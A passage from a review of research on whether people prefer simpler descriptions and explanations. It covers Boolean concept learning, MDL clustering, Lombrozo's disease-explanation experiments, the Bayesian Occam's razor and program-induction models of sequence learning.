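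The success of mental models counts against measuring description length by the shortest formula with "and", "or" and "not", more than against description length in general. A list of models is itself a description, with "or" between the models and "and" within each, and its length is the number of models. This length also explains why "and" is easier than "or", since "a and b" takes one model and "a or b" takes at least two.

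Exemplar theories, a more distant rival, assume that people store individual examples and classify a new object by its similarity to them, without any summary or rule. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* describes most contemporary theories of concept learning as exemplar theories. In the exemplar model ALCOVE, learners can also pay more attention to some features than to others, so a species defined by nucleus size is easy to learn because they can ignore everything else. ALCOVE predicts the order of difficulty of the six types, but Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that it fits Feldman's larger set less well than either algebraic or structural complexity does.

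### What people write down

If difficulty grows with description length, that shows that longer descriptions are harder to learn or remember, but not that people look for the shortest one. A shopper finds a list of twenty items harder to remember than a list of five, whether or not he has tried to shorten either. Similarly, a learner who settles on the first formula that works may do worse on concepts whose shortest formula is long, because every formula for those concepts is long.

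Feldman's task can't distinguish between these possibilities. The training screen showed every member and non-member, so only one classification was correct, and participants never had to choose between a simple hypothesis and a complicated one. They could still have used different formulas for the same classification, but we can't tell which from their button presses.

In an experiment by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, participants learned which positions of three switches turned on a light, and then described the rule. Only 2% of their descriptions were shortest Boolean formulas, and most listed alternatives joined by "or". The correct shortest formulas also did not predict how difficult the task was. *Complexity minimization in rule-based category learning* likewise found that participants used similar rules that were not minimal. These rules fitted RULEX, a model in which learners test simple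 rules and store the exceptions.

People's descriptions of these concepts are the most direct evidence of how they represent them, and they count against the claim that learners find the shortest formula. However, people may use a short rule without being able to put it into words.

### Grouping without a correct answer

In *The logic of human learning*, a comment on Feldman's paper, Chater (2000) called the result important within a restricted domain and asked how far it might generalise. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) extended the approach to concepts defined on two dimensions and reported that an MDL theory gave a good account of how well people learned both regular and irregular concepts.

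Pothos and Chater (2002), in *A simplicity principle in unsupervised human categorization*, asked people to sort objects into as many groups as they liked, with no correct answer. In this task people do choose between descriptions, so it is a better test of whether they prefer short ones.

Their two-part code describes how similar the objects are to one another. Ten objects form 45 pairs, and comparing every two pairs to see which is more alike takes 990 comparisons. Recording each result takes one bit, or 990 bits in all. A grouping shortens the description by implying that any two objects in the same group are more alike than any two in different groups. Two groups of five have 20 pairs within groups and 25 between them, so the grouping implies the results of 20 × 25 = 500 comparisons. Specifying the grouping takes 9 bits, and correcting any wrong results takes more. If none are wrong,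 the total is 990 − 500 + 9 = 499 bits.

(By the formula in the paper, stating that there are no errors should take another 9 bits. Leaving them out hardly matters, because the other clearly structured sets would need about the same.)

The saving of nearly half looks too large because the code uses bits on comparisons whose answers follow from others. If A is more like B than C is like D, and C is more like D than E is like F, then A must be more like B than E is like F, but the code still uses a bit to record that. Ranking the 45 distances instead takes about 186 bits, and the two groups reduce that by about 33. Pothos and Chater knew that their code was wasteful, and argued that this doesn't change which grouping comes out best. Their bit counts are therefore useful for comparing groupings, but not for estimating how much memory a grouping saves.

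The experiment used four sets of ten objects. One set had two equal clusters, one had a big and a small cluster, one had three clusters, and one had little structure. The table shows how many people chose exactly the grouping with the shortest code.

| Task | Participants | Two clusters | Big and small | Three clusters | Little structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw curves around dots on paper | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
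| Sort drawings of stars | 28 | 8 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Sort the same stars for packing in boxes | 28 | 7 | 13 | 17 | 0 |

Ten objects can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so even five people are very unlikely to choose the same grouping by chance. Pothos and Chater set a stricter chance level by assuming that people chose equally often among only the groupings that at least one participant had produced. In the first and third experiments, people chose the predicted grouping significantly more often than this chance level for all three structured sets.

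In the second experiment, the prediction failed for the three clusters, because more people chose a grouping that merged two of them than chose the predicted grouping. The reported test statistic suggests that ten people chose the merged grouping. The discrepancy disappeared in the packing task, but the instructions for that task also asked people to keep similar stars together and use few types of box, which is close to telling them how to get a short code.

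In both star-sorting experiments, people's groupings also saved more bits on the sets where more could be saved, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.97. The correlations cover only four sets, and one set with little structure strongly influences them.

A fourth experiment, with 29 people, used ratings of similarity instead of physical measurements. Participants sorted eleven squares filled with circles and then rated how alike each pair was. The code computed from the average ratings favoured three groups, and 11 of the 29 participants had produced exactly those groups. However, sorting the squares first may have made those in the same group seem more alike.

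Pothos and Chater concede that some Bayesian clustering programs, which assume that each group follows a bell-shaped distribution, should find the same clusters without being told how many there are. The experiments therefore suggest that people prefer compact, well-separated groups. They show that a coding scheme with no adjustable parameters can predict such groups, but not that people choose them because their description is short.

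### Patterns, shapes and memory

A symmetric pattern takes fewer bits to specify because parts of it determine the rest. Vigo recounts work by Garner, who measured symmetry by counting the different patterns produced by rotating and reflecting a given one. A pattern on a square grid can have up to eight such versions. If the basic form is known, specifying the version takes 3 bits when there are eight and none when there is only one. Garner found that people judged patterns with fewer versions to be better.

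Other researchers describe shapes as programs. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Complexity is a unified cognitive kind*, summarise a proposal by Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and others that people represent shapes in a "language of geometry". Its basic symbols are line segments and curves, and operators such as "turn" and "move" combine them. A shape is simple if a short expression in this language generates it.

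Boger and Firestone report that Sablé-Meyer and colleagues compared people with baboons. A symbolic model captured the way people distinguish shapes, while a convolutional neural network, an image-recognition program that compares shapes by visual features, captured the baboons' behaviour. This suggests that ordinary visual similarity is not enough to explain human judgments. It doesn't establish which symbolic language people use, since several languages could describe parallel sides or right angles briefly.

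Sequences can be shortened in the same way. In *Simplicity*, a review of the evidence for simplicity in cognition, Chater and Vitányi (2003) report that people remember a stimulus better, and judge it less random, when they can see more structure in it.

Better memory need not mean fewer bits, as a result on infants' memory for objects shows. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) reports that infants who lose track of four identical objects can keep track of them if an adult calls two of them "dax" and the other two "blickets". The usual explanation is chunking, in which memory treats several items as one unit. But the labels are extra information that a complete description of the scene has to include. The improvement is therefore better evidence of a limit on the number of separate units than of a limit on the total number of bits.

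### One sense of complexity or several

The experiments described so far measure complexity by counting different things: mentions of features, comparisons between pairs, or lines and turns. In 11 experiments with 1,500 participants, Boger and Firestone asked whether people nevertheless recognise a common quantity across these measures.

In most of the experiments, people first made twelve choices between a simple and a complex item of one kind, such as two geometric shapes. They earned points for always choosing the complex one or, in other cases, the simple one. Then they chose between two items of a new kind. If they had learned only "choose the shape with more corners", they would have had to guess.

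Of 95 people, 86% carried the rule over between shapes and arrays of coloured dots. The figure was 78% between shapes and strings of letters, 72% between shapes and melodies, and 64% between shapes and mathematical expressions. An experiment with 459 people tested all ten pairings of these five kinds of stimulus, and nine showed transfer above chance. The exception was the pairing of letter strings with mathematical expressions, at 56.5%. People also carried the rule over between dot arrays and 3D-printed shapes that they could touch but not see.

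Boger and Firestone tested the rival explanation that people had learned to choose "more" of anything. They used squares that differed in colour saturation, brightness or size, and found no transfer to any of them.

These controls rule out a general preference for greater magnitude, but not a preference for more parts. The complex melodies were longer, the complex words had more syllables and the complex expressions were more elaborate, whereas a brighter square has no more parts than a darker one. Description length does not always increase with the number of parts, since a long melody that repeats one note has a short program and a much shorter irregular melody may need a longer program. Asking people to choose between two such melodies would test whether they transfer description length or something closer to a count of parts.

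Another experiment tested whether irrelevant complexity in one domain affects judgments in another. Forty-eight people judged which of two words was more complex while ignoring a shape above each word. They answered 57 milliseconds faster, and were right about 2.5 percentage points more often, when the more complex shape was above the more complex word.

In the last experiment, 150 people chose the more beautiful of two items, with the five kinds of item mixed at random. People who preferred complex items of one kind tended to prefer them in others. The reported consistency of 0.37 is for a person's average over all five kinds, and it implies a correlation of only about 0.10 between any two kinds, so a person's liking for complex shapes predicts very little about their taste in melodies.

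The results support a sense of complexity, shared across shapes, sounds and words, that people can use when a task calls for it. They fit equally well with a separate measure for each, provided people can compare their outputs across the three. Boger and Firestone accept that such specialised measures may exist alongside a shared one. Because the experiments used no common description language, they don't show that the shared quantity is a length in bits.

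### The assumed language and the limited search

Chater and Vitányi name two difficulties in testing whether people prefer simple descriptions. The first, the representation problem, is that what counts as a short description depends on how the mind represents the stimulus, and psychologists disagree about how it does.

The length of a rule can depend heavily on which connectives the language includes. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird ask why the language should not include "or else", which means one or the other but not both. With this connective, the rule for the type VI amoeba species becomes "small or else dark or else round", and its length drops from 10 to 3. The rule for type V also drops to 3, while type III still needs 4. Type VI, the hardest type to learn, now has a shorter rule than type III, which people learn much more easily.

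An even plainer language for three features is a table with one bit for each of the eight possible amoebas, which specifies any species in 8 bits. A learner who stored such tables would find all six types equally hard. The observed order of difficulty is therefore evidence about the language people use, but a test of simplicity requires independent evidence about that language.

One rule turned a light on when its switches were all on or all off. Stating this rule with only "and", "or" and "not" takes at least six mentions of a switch, and every theory that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird review predicts that it should be difficult. Participants found it easy and described it with the word "all". Their descriptions also compared the positions of switches and counted how many pointed to the right, which the Boolean language can express only at length.

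The second difficulty is that people might prefer the simplest description they can find but fail to find a simpler one. Even Pothos and Chater's computer program doesn't search all 115,975 groupings of ten objects. It starts with ten separate groups and repeatedly merges two of them, as long as this shortens the code.

Feldman's original lengths may have predicted performance better than the correct ones because people, like his method, simplify by factoring and stop before they reach the minimum. But the method was a convenient way to calculate lengths, not a theory of how people search, so the better fit may be an accident.

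The two difficulties also make the hypothesis hard to refute. If people don't prefer the shortest description, one can say that they use a different description language or that their search ended early. Chater and Vitányi accept that precise predictions require a full model, with assumptions about representation and perhaps about search. Yet they list as supporting evidence that code length "closely" predicts how fast people learn Boolean concepts. "Closely" was too strong even for Feldman's original lengths, which explained about 30% of the variance.

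### Endress's objection

Endress argues that formal simplicity is generally unrelated to what people find easy to learn. He proposes that the mind comes with a particular set of operations, and that a regularity is easy to learn if one of them happens to detect it.

One of Endress's examples is symmetry. People notice that the two halves of a figure mirror each other more readily than they notice that one half is a shifted copy of the other. Yet the mirror image takes an extra step to produce, because the copied half has to be reversed as well as shifted. A defender of description length could reply that the visual system may have a single operation for mirror images. Endress would agree, but then that operation explains the result, which the formal count of steps didn't predict.

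A stronger example is that people can learn a pattern in some materials but not in others. Seven-month-old infants notice the pattern ABB in syllables such as "dubaba" and recognise it in new syllables. People and many animals can also learn such patterns in tones or pictures. But Endress and Hauser found that adults failed to learn them when A and B were parts of speech, as in noun–verb–verb. The adults could identify nouns and verbs and learn other rules about their order. They could also learn repetition patterns over categories of meaning, such as animals and clothes.

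The formula ABB is equally short in every case, so its length can't explain why people learn the pattern in one kind of material and not in another. A description language could give repeated syllables a short codeword and repeated parts of speech a long one, but researchers would have to choose those lengths based on what people learn, so using them to explain the same observations would be circular. The lengths would be useful if they also predicted performance in new tasks.

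Endress also disputes Chater and Vitányi's use of the invariance theorem to argue that the choice of language doesn't matter, up to an additive constant. His objection, which is correct for stimuli this small, is that a bounded difference in program length doesn't preserve order. One task may have a shorter program than another in one language but a longer program in a different language. For example, adding "or else" to the language reverses the order of Types III and VI.

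His case against MDL starts from Brent and Cartwright's model of how infants might find words in continuous speech. A simplified version adds the number of words in a vocabulary, the number of letters needed to spell them, and the number of words needed to write the speech with that vocabulary. For "thedogbitesthedog", a vocabulary of single letters gives 9 + 9 + 17 = 35 units. Storing the whole string as one word gives 1 + 17 + 1 = 19. The vocabulary "thedog" and "bites" gives 2 + 11 + 3 = 16, the lowest of the three. Brent and Cartwright used their model to show that speech contains enough information to find many word boundaries, and did not present it as a realistic account of infants.

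Endress imagines a learner who minimises such a total and hears "dog" many times in a row, then "pig" equally often. Under Brent and Cartwright's cost function, if each word occurs N times, the best unit to store contains about √(N/(3 log₂ 5)) repetitions of a word. At two words a second, the learner should store "dogdogdog" after one minute, four repetitions after two minutes, and five after three. Endress considers this prediction implausible at best.

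The prediction counts against this cost function as a model of people, but it arises because the function has no short way to encode repetition. In a language with an instruction like *rep* from the melody programs, "dog, sixty times" is short, so there is no reason to store "dogdogdog". The example shows again that the choice of language needs independent support, and it leaves open whether people minimise description length in a better language.

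Endress also doubts that learners need to save memory. A typical college-aged adult knows about 50,000 words, and people can remember very large numbers of pictures. This weakens the idea that the mind shortens descriptions for lack of space. But Chater and Vitányi favor short descriptions mainly because they help with prediction. They cite a mathematical result that predictions from the shortest code for past data very probably become largely correct, which would help a learner with any amount of memory.

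## Experiments on which explanation people choose

Unlike Feldman's task, an experiment that offers people two explanations, both of which account for the facts, can show which one they prefer. Even then, a preference for the simpler one can have several sources, and Bayes' rule separates some of them. For explanations A and B of data D,

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D|A) / P(D|B)].

The first ratio on the right compares the priors, the explanations' probabilities before anyone saw D. The second compares the likelihoods, the probabilities of D under each explanation. A doctor may favour one disease over two because of the priors, since single diseases are more common than pairs. The likelihoods may also favour one disease, because two diseases could produce so many combinations of symptoms that the patient's combination has little probability under that explanation. The doctor may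 also find the probability of a pair tedious to calculate, or may like single causes without thinking them more probable.

Experiments can remove these sources one at a time. If participants know how common each disease is and that it always causes its symptoms, they know the priors and likelihoods, so any preference that these don't justify must have another source. Doing the arithmetic for participants removes the effort of calculation. Asking some participants how probable an explanation is, and others how satisfying it is, helps separate what people believe from what they like.

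### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) described an alien, Treda, who has two symptoms, sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two other diseases always cause one each. When participants weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. That choice may be sensible, since having one disease is more likely than having two if all three are about equally rare.

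In the next experiment, 144 people also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50, while the other two became more common from one group of participants to the next. In a third experiment, 108 people saw test results for 75 aliens per disease instead of reading numbers. The table shows five of the eight sets of frequencies.

| Aliens with each of the other two diseases | Probability of the single disease : the pair | Chose the single disease (read numbers) | Chose the single disease (saw cases) |
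|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 15:1 | 94% | 96% |
| 195 and 214 | 9:10 | 89% | 59% |
| 250 and 220 | 2:3 | 61% | not tested |
| 268 and 280 | 1:2 | 67% | 56% |
| 610 and 620 | 1:10 | 39% | 41% |

Lombrozo compared these choices with those of an ideal group that chooses each explanation as often as it is true. The participants who read numbers responded to changes in probability about as strongly as the ideal group, but they favoured the single disease by a constant factor of about four (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6). The fitted curve implies that half of them would choose the pair when it was about five times as probable as the single disease. For participants who saw cases, the ratio was about three and a half.

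Lombrozo describes this preference as a higher prior for the simpler explanation, equivalent to starting out 79% confident in it. Those are odds of about four to one, so in terms of code length, people acted as if describing the pair took about two more bits than its frequency justifies. But the frequencies are already the priors in this problem, so a Bayesian has no reason to add a preference for simplicity. The 79% also comes from a group in which each person answered once, so it may not match what any one of them believed.

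People's preference for the simpler explanation may be larger than the factor of four suggests. The ratios in the table apply if people took "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome" to leave open whether Treda has the other diseases too. If they took it to mean that Treda has only that disease, the ratio in the last row, where two people in five still chose the less probable explanation, is about 1:290.

A fourth experiment used the 2:3 frequencies and added that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases. Only 17% of participants now chose the single disease, compared with 61% before. When Lombrozo instead left this number out and asked for the most likely explanation, 46% chose the single disease, which is not reliably different from 61%. People who preferred single causes could have chosen one just as easily when given the number, so the drop suggests that the earlier choices had more to do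 with the effort of working out the probability than with such a preference. Inability to do the calculation was not the main reason either, since 69% of participants in the second experiment solved a similar probability problem correctly, and whether they solved it had little to do with which explanation they chose.

People's choices were also related to what they remembered. Among those who saw cases in which the pair was two or ten times as probable, people who chose the single disease later estimated its frequency at 19% and 29% on average, while those who chose the pair estimated it at 8% and 10%. The true figure was 6.7%. Lombrozo argues that committing to an explanation inflated the estimate. But people gave their estimates only after choosing, so some may have overestimated the disease's frequency from the start and chosen it for that reason.

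### Probability, satisfaction and efficiency

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, separately measured possible sources of the preference for simpler explanations. In their first study, 233 people rated the one-disease and two-disease explanations on a 100-point scale, some for probability and others for how satisfying they were. Participants then estimated the priors and likelihoods. They gave the single disease a higher prior (33% against 23%) and a higher likelihood (81% against 66%). These differences explained only part of the preference. The single disease scored 36 points higher overall, and still scored 27 points higher after the analysis allowed for both estimates.

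In the second study, another 233 people received those estimates as facts about the aliens. The remaining preference fell from about 28 points to 13 in ratings of probability, but only from 28 to 24 in ratings of satisfaction, a drop that could be due to chance. So people seem to rely on simplicity partly in place of a calculation they find hard, and this part of the preference shrinks when the calculation gets easier. The other part makes simple explanations more satisfying whether or not the calculation is hard. It could be a taste for simplicity or come from the ease of holding one cause in mind. Endress would expect the latter, since he holds that people prefer simpler hypotheses only when these are easier to process.

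People may prefer simpler explanations partly because they reason wrongly about absent causes. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo told 291 people about antique clocks that both run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, while worn gears only make a clock run slow and a winding malfunction only makes it skip hours. Participants compared "spring-plugs, and neither of the others" with "gears and winding, and not spring-plugs".

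If each fault occurs in 20% of clocks, the first explanation is four times as probable as the second (12.8% against 3.2%). If each occurs in 80%, the odds are reversed, because absent faults are now unusual and the first explanation requires two of them. Participants nevertheless favoured the single fault in both cases, by 1.8 and 1.1 points on a scale from −5 to 5. They seem to have compared one fault with two and ignored the absent faults. In a later study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo made the absences affect the outcome (for example, four ounces of oil are missing, and refilling an extra machine would have used more), and this weakened the preference for the single fault.

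Sehl, Friedman and Denison propose that people like simple explanations because they like efficient means to an end. According to Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, they ran seven preregistered experiments with 2,820 people. Participants learned of a simple and a complex way to produce an outcome. Some judged which was the more appealing explanation of the outcome, and others judged which was the more appealing way to produce it. Both groups preferred the simple way when they had no statistics, but the preference often weakened or reversed in both groups when they learned how common or reliable the causes were.

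A shared preference for efficiency could explain this parallel, but so could probability. A method with fewer steps has fewer chances to fail, and an explanation with fewer causes requires fewer events to have happened. The preference for simpler explanations also depends on how the causes work together. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found a strong preference for one cause over two when the two produced separate effects. The preference was modest when two causes had to act jointly to produce one effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement.

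### How averaging penalises flexibility

The fact that people find simple theories beautiful and easy to understand doesn't show why simplicity should matter to whether a theory is true, as Sober (2026) points out in *Ockham's Razor*. Bayesian statistics offers one reason, which Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols (2018) illustrate in *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People* with a coin that lands heads four times in ten tosses.

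One hypothesis is that the coin is fair, which gives this result a probability of 0.21. A more flexible hypothesis allows the probability of heads to be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8, all equally likely in advance. Its best setting, 0.4, fits better than the fair coin, giving the result a probability of 0.25. But the hypothesis doesn't specify that setting, so its likelihood is the average over all eight, which is only 0.11 because most of them fit badly. If the hypotheses have equal priors, the fair coin is nearly twice as probable. The flexible hypothesis is less probable because it spreads its probability over many results that did not occur, even though no term in the calculation penalises complexity.

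Adding the settings 0.9 and 1.0 lowers the average further, to 0.09, although there is still only one free parameter. Blanchard and colleagues tested whether people respond to this difference. They asked 178 participants which of two equally common frog-like species a family of three belonged to. Each family member had two red spots, and offspring inherit their number of spots from their mother. A quarter of the first species have two spots. One group of participants was told that members of the second species always have two spots, another that they have any number from one to four, and a third that they have any number from one to 100.

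The likelihood of the second species is therefore 1, 0.25 or 0.01. On a scale from 1 (strongly favouring the first species) to 6 (strongly favouring the second), the average answers were 4.6, 4.0 and 2.6. People thus penalised a hypothesis for allowing a wider range of values, even though the number of parameters stayed the same. They also penalised flexibility in the second experiment, where the flexible hypothesis could fit the data perfectly at one setting and the probabilities were too hard to calculate.

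### Four components of flexibility

These experiments show that people penalise flexibility, but not whether they penalise it by the right amount. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, built a task in which they could calculate the right amount. Participants saw two black shapes, representing flower beds, and ten red dots, representing seeds from one flower, and had to say which bed the flower was in. The flower was equally likely to be anywhere along its bed, and the seeds were scattered around it.

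Suppose one bed is a single point and the other is a horizontal line, one unit long and one unit above the point. The seeds scatter with a standard deviation of one unit. If the centre of the ten seeds lies exactly halfway between the beds, the nearest place on the line fits as well as the point does. But the probability of the seeds averaged over the whole line is 0.70 times its value at that nearest place. An ideal observer, a simulated participant who applies Bayes' rule exactly, therefore gives the point a probability of 59%.

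In general, the likelihood of a family of hypotheses M is

p(X|M) = ∫ p(X|θ) w(θ) dθ,

where X is the data, θ is a setting of the parameters and w(θ) is its prior. For a reasonably large number of observations N, the logarithm of this integral is approximately the logarithm of the best fit, minus four penalties.

- Dimensionality depends on the number of free parameters, d, and equals (d/2) log₂(N/2π) bits. The point has no free parameters and the line has one, which costs 0.34 bits for ten seeds and half a bit more each time the number of seeds doubles.
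- Volume measures how many distinguishable probability distributions the family contains. For a line, it is the logarithm of the length in units of the scatter, so a line three units long costs 1.6 bits more than one of one unit.
- The boundary penalty applies when the best-fitting place is at the end of the shape. Suppose a vertical line stands above the seeds and a horizontal one lies equally far below. The vertical line's lower tip is its nearest place, and the next-best places lie on only one side of it. With the seeds' centre half a unit from each line, the average fit is 0.16 of the best fit for the vertical line and 0.70 for the horizontal one.
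- Robustness depends on how the shape curves near its best-fitting place. If an arc bends around the seeds, many of its places are almost as close as the nearest one. If it bends away from them, few are, and the average fit is lower.

Earlier derivations assumed that the best-fitting setting lies inside the allowed range. Piasini and colleagues added the boundary penalty for the case where it lies on the edge.

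The 202 participants each made 500 choices online, in four groups of about 50. Each group saw one pair of shapes, designed mainly to test one of the four components. Always choosing the nearest shape would have lowered an ideal observer's accuracy by only about 1%, or five choices in 500. Participants learned their score only after every hundred choices, so they had little chance to learn a bias from feedback.

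Piasini and colleagues estimated how strongly each component affected choices, relative to the distance between seeds and shapes. An ideal observer has a sensitivity of 1 to every component, and someone who always chooses the nearest shape has a sensitivity of 0. In a second experiment, 201 other people saw the same kinds of displays but had to choose the shape closest to the centre of the dots, so any sensitivity above 0 would lead to mistakes.

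| Component | Sensitivity when asked for the source (ideal: 1) | Sensitivity when asked for the closest shape (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Robustness | 2.21 | 2.27 |
| Boundary | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume | 0.23 | 0.19 |

All the estimates are positive, so people leaned towards the less flexible shape on every component. Only the boundary penalty was close to ideal. With the dimensionality component alone, an ideal observer would switch from the point to the line when the seeds' centre is about 52% of the way up, while people's measured sensitivity implies that they would switch at about 61%. By contrast, people penalised length too little, treating a line three times as long as another as if it were only 1.3 times as long. The length estimate is less than two standard deviations above zero in the first experiment, so the evidence that people are sensitive to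 length at all is fairly weak.

People varied widely, and those whose sensitivity to dimensionality or robustness was further from ideal tended to be less accurate. This suggests that the penalties help when they are about the right size.

Piasini and colleagues conclude that people naturally average over the possible positions instead of considering only the best one. The second experiment partly supports this, because the bias persisted when it could only do harm. But someone who averaged correctly would have a sensitivity of about 1 to all four components, and people's sensitivities ranged from 0.2 to 4.7. People may use rougher methods that favour the same shapes. For example, someone who compared the seeds with the middle of each shape would sometimes choose the point when part of the line was closer.

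One explanation Piasini and colleagues offer is that people give more weight to features that are easier to compute, such as the number of free parameters. They suggest that volume is hard to compute because it requires adding up everything the family can explain. But in their reply to reviewers, they acknowledge that volume in this case is just the logarithm of a line's length, which may not be hard to judge. This makes it harder to attribute people's low sensitivity to volume to the effort of computing it.

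Piasini and colleagues also trained neural networks on the task. Fifty trained to identify the source came close to the ideal sensitivities, and fifty trained to pick the closest shape had sensitivities near zero. The researchers take the contrast as a sign that the human bias is inherent. But the training set for identifying the source contained 250,000 trials, while people had only a brief tutorial and occasional scores, so the comparison doesn't show how people would choose after similar training.

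In December 2025, eLife published *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* as an unrevised preprint with its reviews, and its editors called the evidence "convincing". One referee worried that four pairs of shapes were too few to show that the results generalise. Piasini and colleagues replied that the boundary and robustness penalties change with the position of the seeds, so each pair tests a range of values. They accepted that dimensionality and volume take only two values each and that a wider range of shapes would be worth testing. The concern is therefore most serious for dimensionality and volume, which had the largest and smallest measured sensitivities.

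The same referee thought the task was closer to statistical inference or perceptual judgement than to "decision-making". Piasini and colleagues promised to clarify that they use the term in a sense that overlaps with perceptual judgement. The distinction affects how far the result extends, because a bias in judging where dots came from may not carry over to choosing between diagnoses, where people reason about named causes and can take as long as they like.

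### Counting causes, bits and distributions

Apart from a constant for the precision of measurement, log₂(1/p(X|M)) is the number of bits that the Bayesian mixture code for the family M uses to encode the data. An ideal observer with equal priors therefore chooses the bed that gives the seeds the shorter code. The four Bayesian penalties together are the extra bits this code uses compared with a code based on the best-fitting member of the family. Normalized maximum likelihood gives nearly the same penalty for dimensionality and volume. For 100 coin tosses, the Bayesian penalties for these two add up to ½ log₂(100/2π) + log₂ π, or 3.6 bits, while the exact normalized maximum likelihood penalty, called the parametric complexity, is 3.7 bits.

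But these bits describe the data once the family is known. A complete description must also state the family, and the length of that statement depends little on how flexible the family is. The number of causes is different from both of these lengths, as the following pairs show.

| Pair of explanations | Fewer causes or free parameters | Shorter to state | Fewer distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks in which each fault is present 80% of the time: spring-plugs only, or gears and winding only | Spring-plugs | Gears and winding, by 2 bits | Equal |
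| Frogs with 1 to 4 spots, or with 1 to 100 | Equal | 1 to 4, by a few bits at most | 1 to 4, by a factor of 25 |
| A point with 20 random binary digits in each coordinate, or a line between two simple endpoints | The point | The line | The point |

For the clocks, a code that matches the frequencies uses 0.3 bits to state that a fault is present and 2.3 bits to state that it is absent. "Spring-plugs only" takes 5.0 bits and "gears and winding only" takes 3.0 bits, so the explanation with fewer causes has the longer description. For the random point, stating the position takes 40 bits, but the hypothesis then has no flexibility.

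Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, distinguish the total number of causes in an explanation from the number of root causes, which the explanation itself leaves unexplained. An explanation in which one disease causes two others has three causes in total but only one root cause. The number of root causes, rather than the total, predicted which explanations people preferred.

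None of these experiments isolates a preference for short programs. Participants in the flower-bed task could see all the shapes, and each shape was equally likely to be the source, so the length of a shape's own description should not have affected the answer. A direct test would use two curves with the same length and the same bend near the seeds, one of which continues as a regular wave and the other irregularly. The Bayesian penalties would then be nearly equal, and a consistent preference for the regular curve would be evidence that people also penalize a hypothesis for the length of its own description.

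## Models of people as learners of short programs

The experiments so far mostly assign each stimulus or explanation a single complexity score and compare it with people's performance or choices. A model that constructs programs itself can predict more, such as which notes of a melody someone will get wrong and where they will pause. Building such a model also requires researchers to commit to a description language and a search method, which they could otherwise adjust after seeing the results.

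### Error, length and search

The learner that Zhou and colleagues simulated in 2024 hears a melody X and looks for a program π whose output X̂ has few wrong notes. Its objective is to

minimise d(X, X̂), with L(π) ≤ R and N ≤ S.

Here d is the number of wrong notes (the Hamming distance), L(π) is the description length of the program, and N is the number of programs the learner considers. R is the limit on the rate, and S is the search budget. Neither Shannon's rate-distortion function nor the algorithmic one has a term like S, because both concern which representations exist, regardless of how long it takes to find them.

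The length of a program π is −log₂ p(π), where the prior p comes from a grammar. The grammar builds each program as a tree by choosing instructions and their notes and counts, and all options of the same type are equally likely.

This number only approximates the shortest description of the output. Several programs can print the same notes. For example, *rep*(C,4) prints the same four notes as *rep*(C,2) twice in a row, and is shorter. The shortest description of X̂ in the chosen language is

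L(X̂) = min { −log₂ p(π) : π prints X̂ },

and a learner who has considered twenty programs may not have come across it. The length of the chosen program is therefore an upper bound on L(X̂), which is itself only an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant.

Shorter programs are also easier to find. The learner draws its candidates from the prior, so a given program of l bits turns up about once in 2^l draws. Even a learner that selected programs only for low error would usually end up with a short one if it could try only a few candidates. A simplicity bias in someone's behaviour therefore doesn't show that they are saving memory.

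### A seven-note tune

Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, replace the limit on length with a price. Their learner minimises

d(X, X̂) + β L(X̂),

where β is the number of wrong notes the learner would accept to save one bit.

In their example, the learner first hears D, E, F, B. Suppose the alphabet has six notes, D, E, F, G, A and B, and *up* climbs one note of it at a time instead of one semitone. Then *up*(D,3) prints DEFG, which gets three of the four notes right. Three more Bs follow, making the tune DEFBBBB, and the learner can now reinterpret the first B as the start of a run. The paper gives the revised program as *up*(D,3) followed by *rep*(B,4), but that prints eight notes, DEFGBBBB. Changing the run to *rep*(B,3) gives seven notes with one error, while keeping *rep*(B,4) and changing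 the climb to *up*(D,2) gives the exact tune.

In the earlier toy language, but with six notes instead of twelve, any instruction with its note and count takes 7.6 bits.

The lengths change once the learner has a program library. In an adaptor grammar, the kind of model that Zhou and colleagues use, the learner stores the subprograms it has used and becomes more likely to use them again. If the library records C uses of K different subprograms, and M of those uses are of one particular subprogram, then

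P(reuse that subprogram) = (M − s)/(α + C),

P(construct a new one) = (α + sK)/(α + C).

The constants α and s control how readily the learner constructs something new. Suppose α = 1 and s = 0.2, and the library records ten uses of four subprograms, including four uses of *up*(D,3). Reusing *up*(D,3) then has a probability of 3.8/11, so it takes 1.5 bits instead of 7.6. Constructing a new subprogram has a probability of only 1.8/11, which adds 2.6 bits to the length of every subprogram outside the library. (By the Kraft inequality, some descriptions have to get longer if others get shorter.)

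If none of the other instructions below are in the library, the description lengths in bits are as follows.

| Program | Output | Wrong notes | Length without library | Length with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *up*(D,2), *rep*(B,4) | DEFBBBB | 0 | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| *up*(D,3), *rep*(B,3) | DEFGBBB | 1 | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| *rep*(B,7) | BBBBBBB | 3 | 7.6 | 10.2 |

The second program has an advantage over the first only if the learner has the library. It is then the best of the three when avoiding a wrong note is worth between 0.8 and 8.7 bits. A learner who has heard many three-step climbs will therefore tend to misremember the tune with a G in it, while a learner with a different history may remember it correctly.

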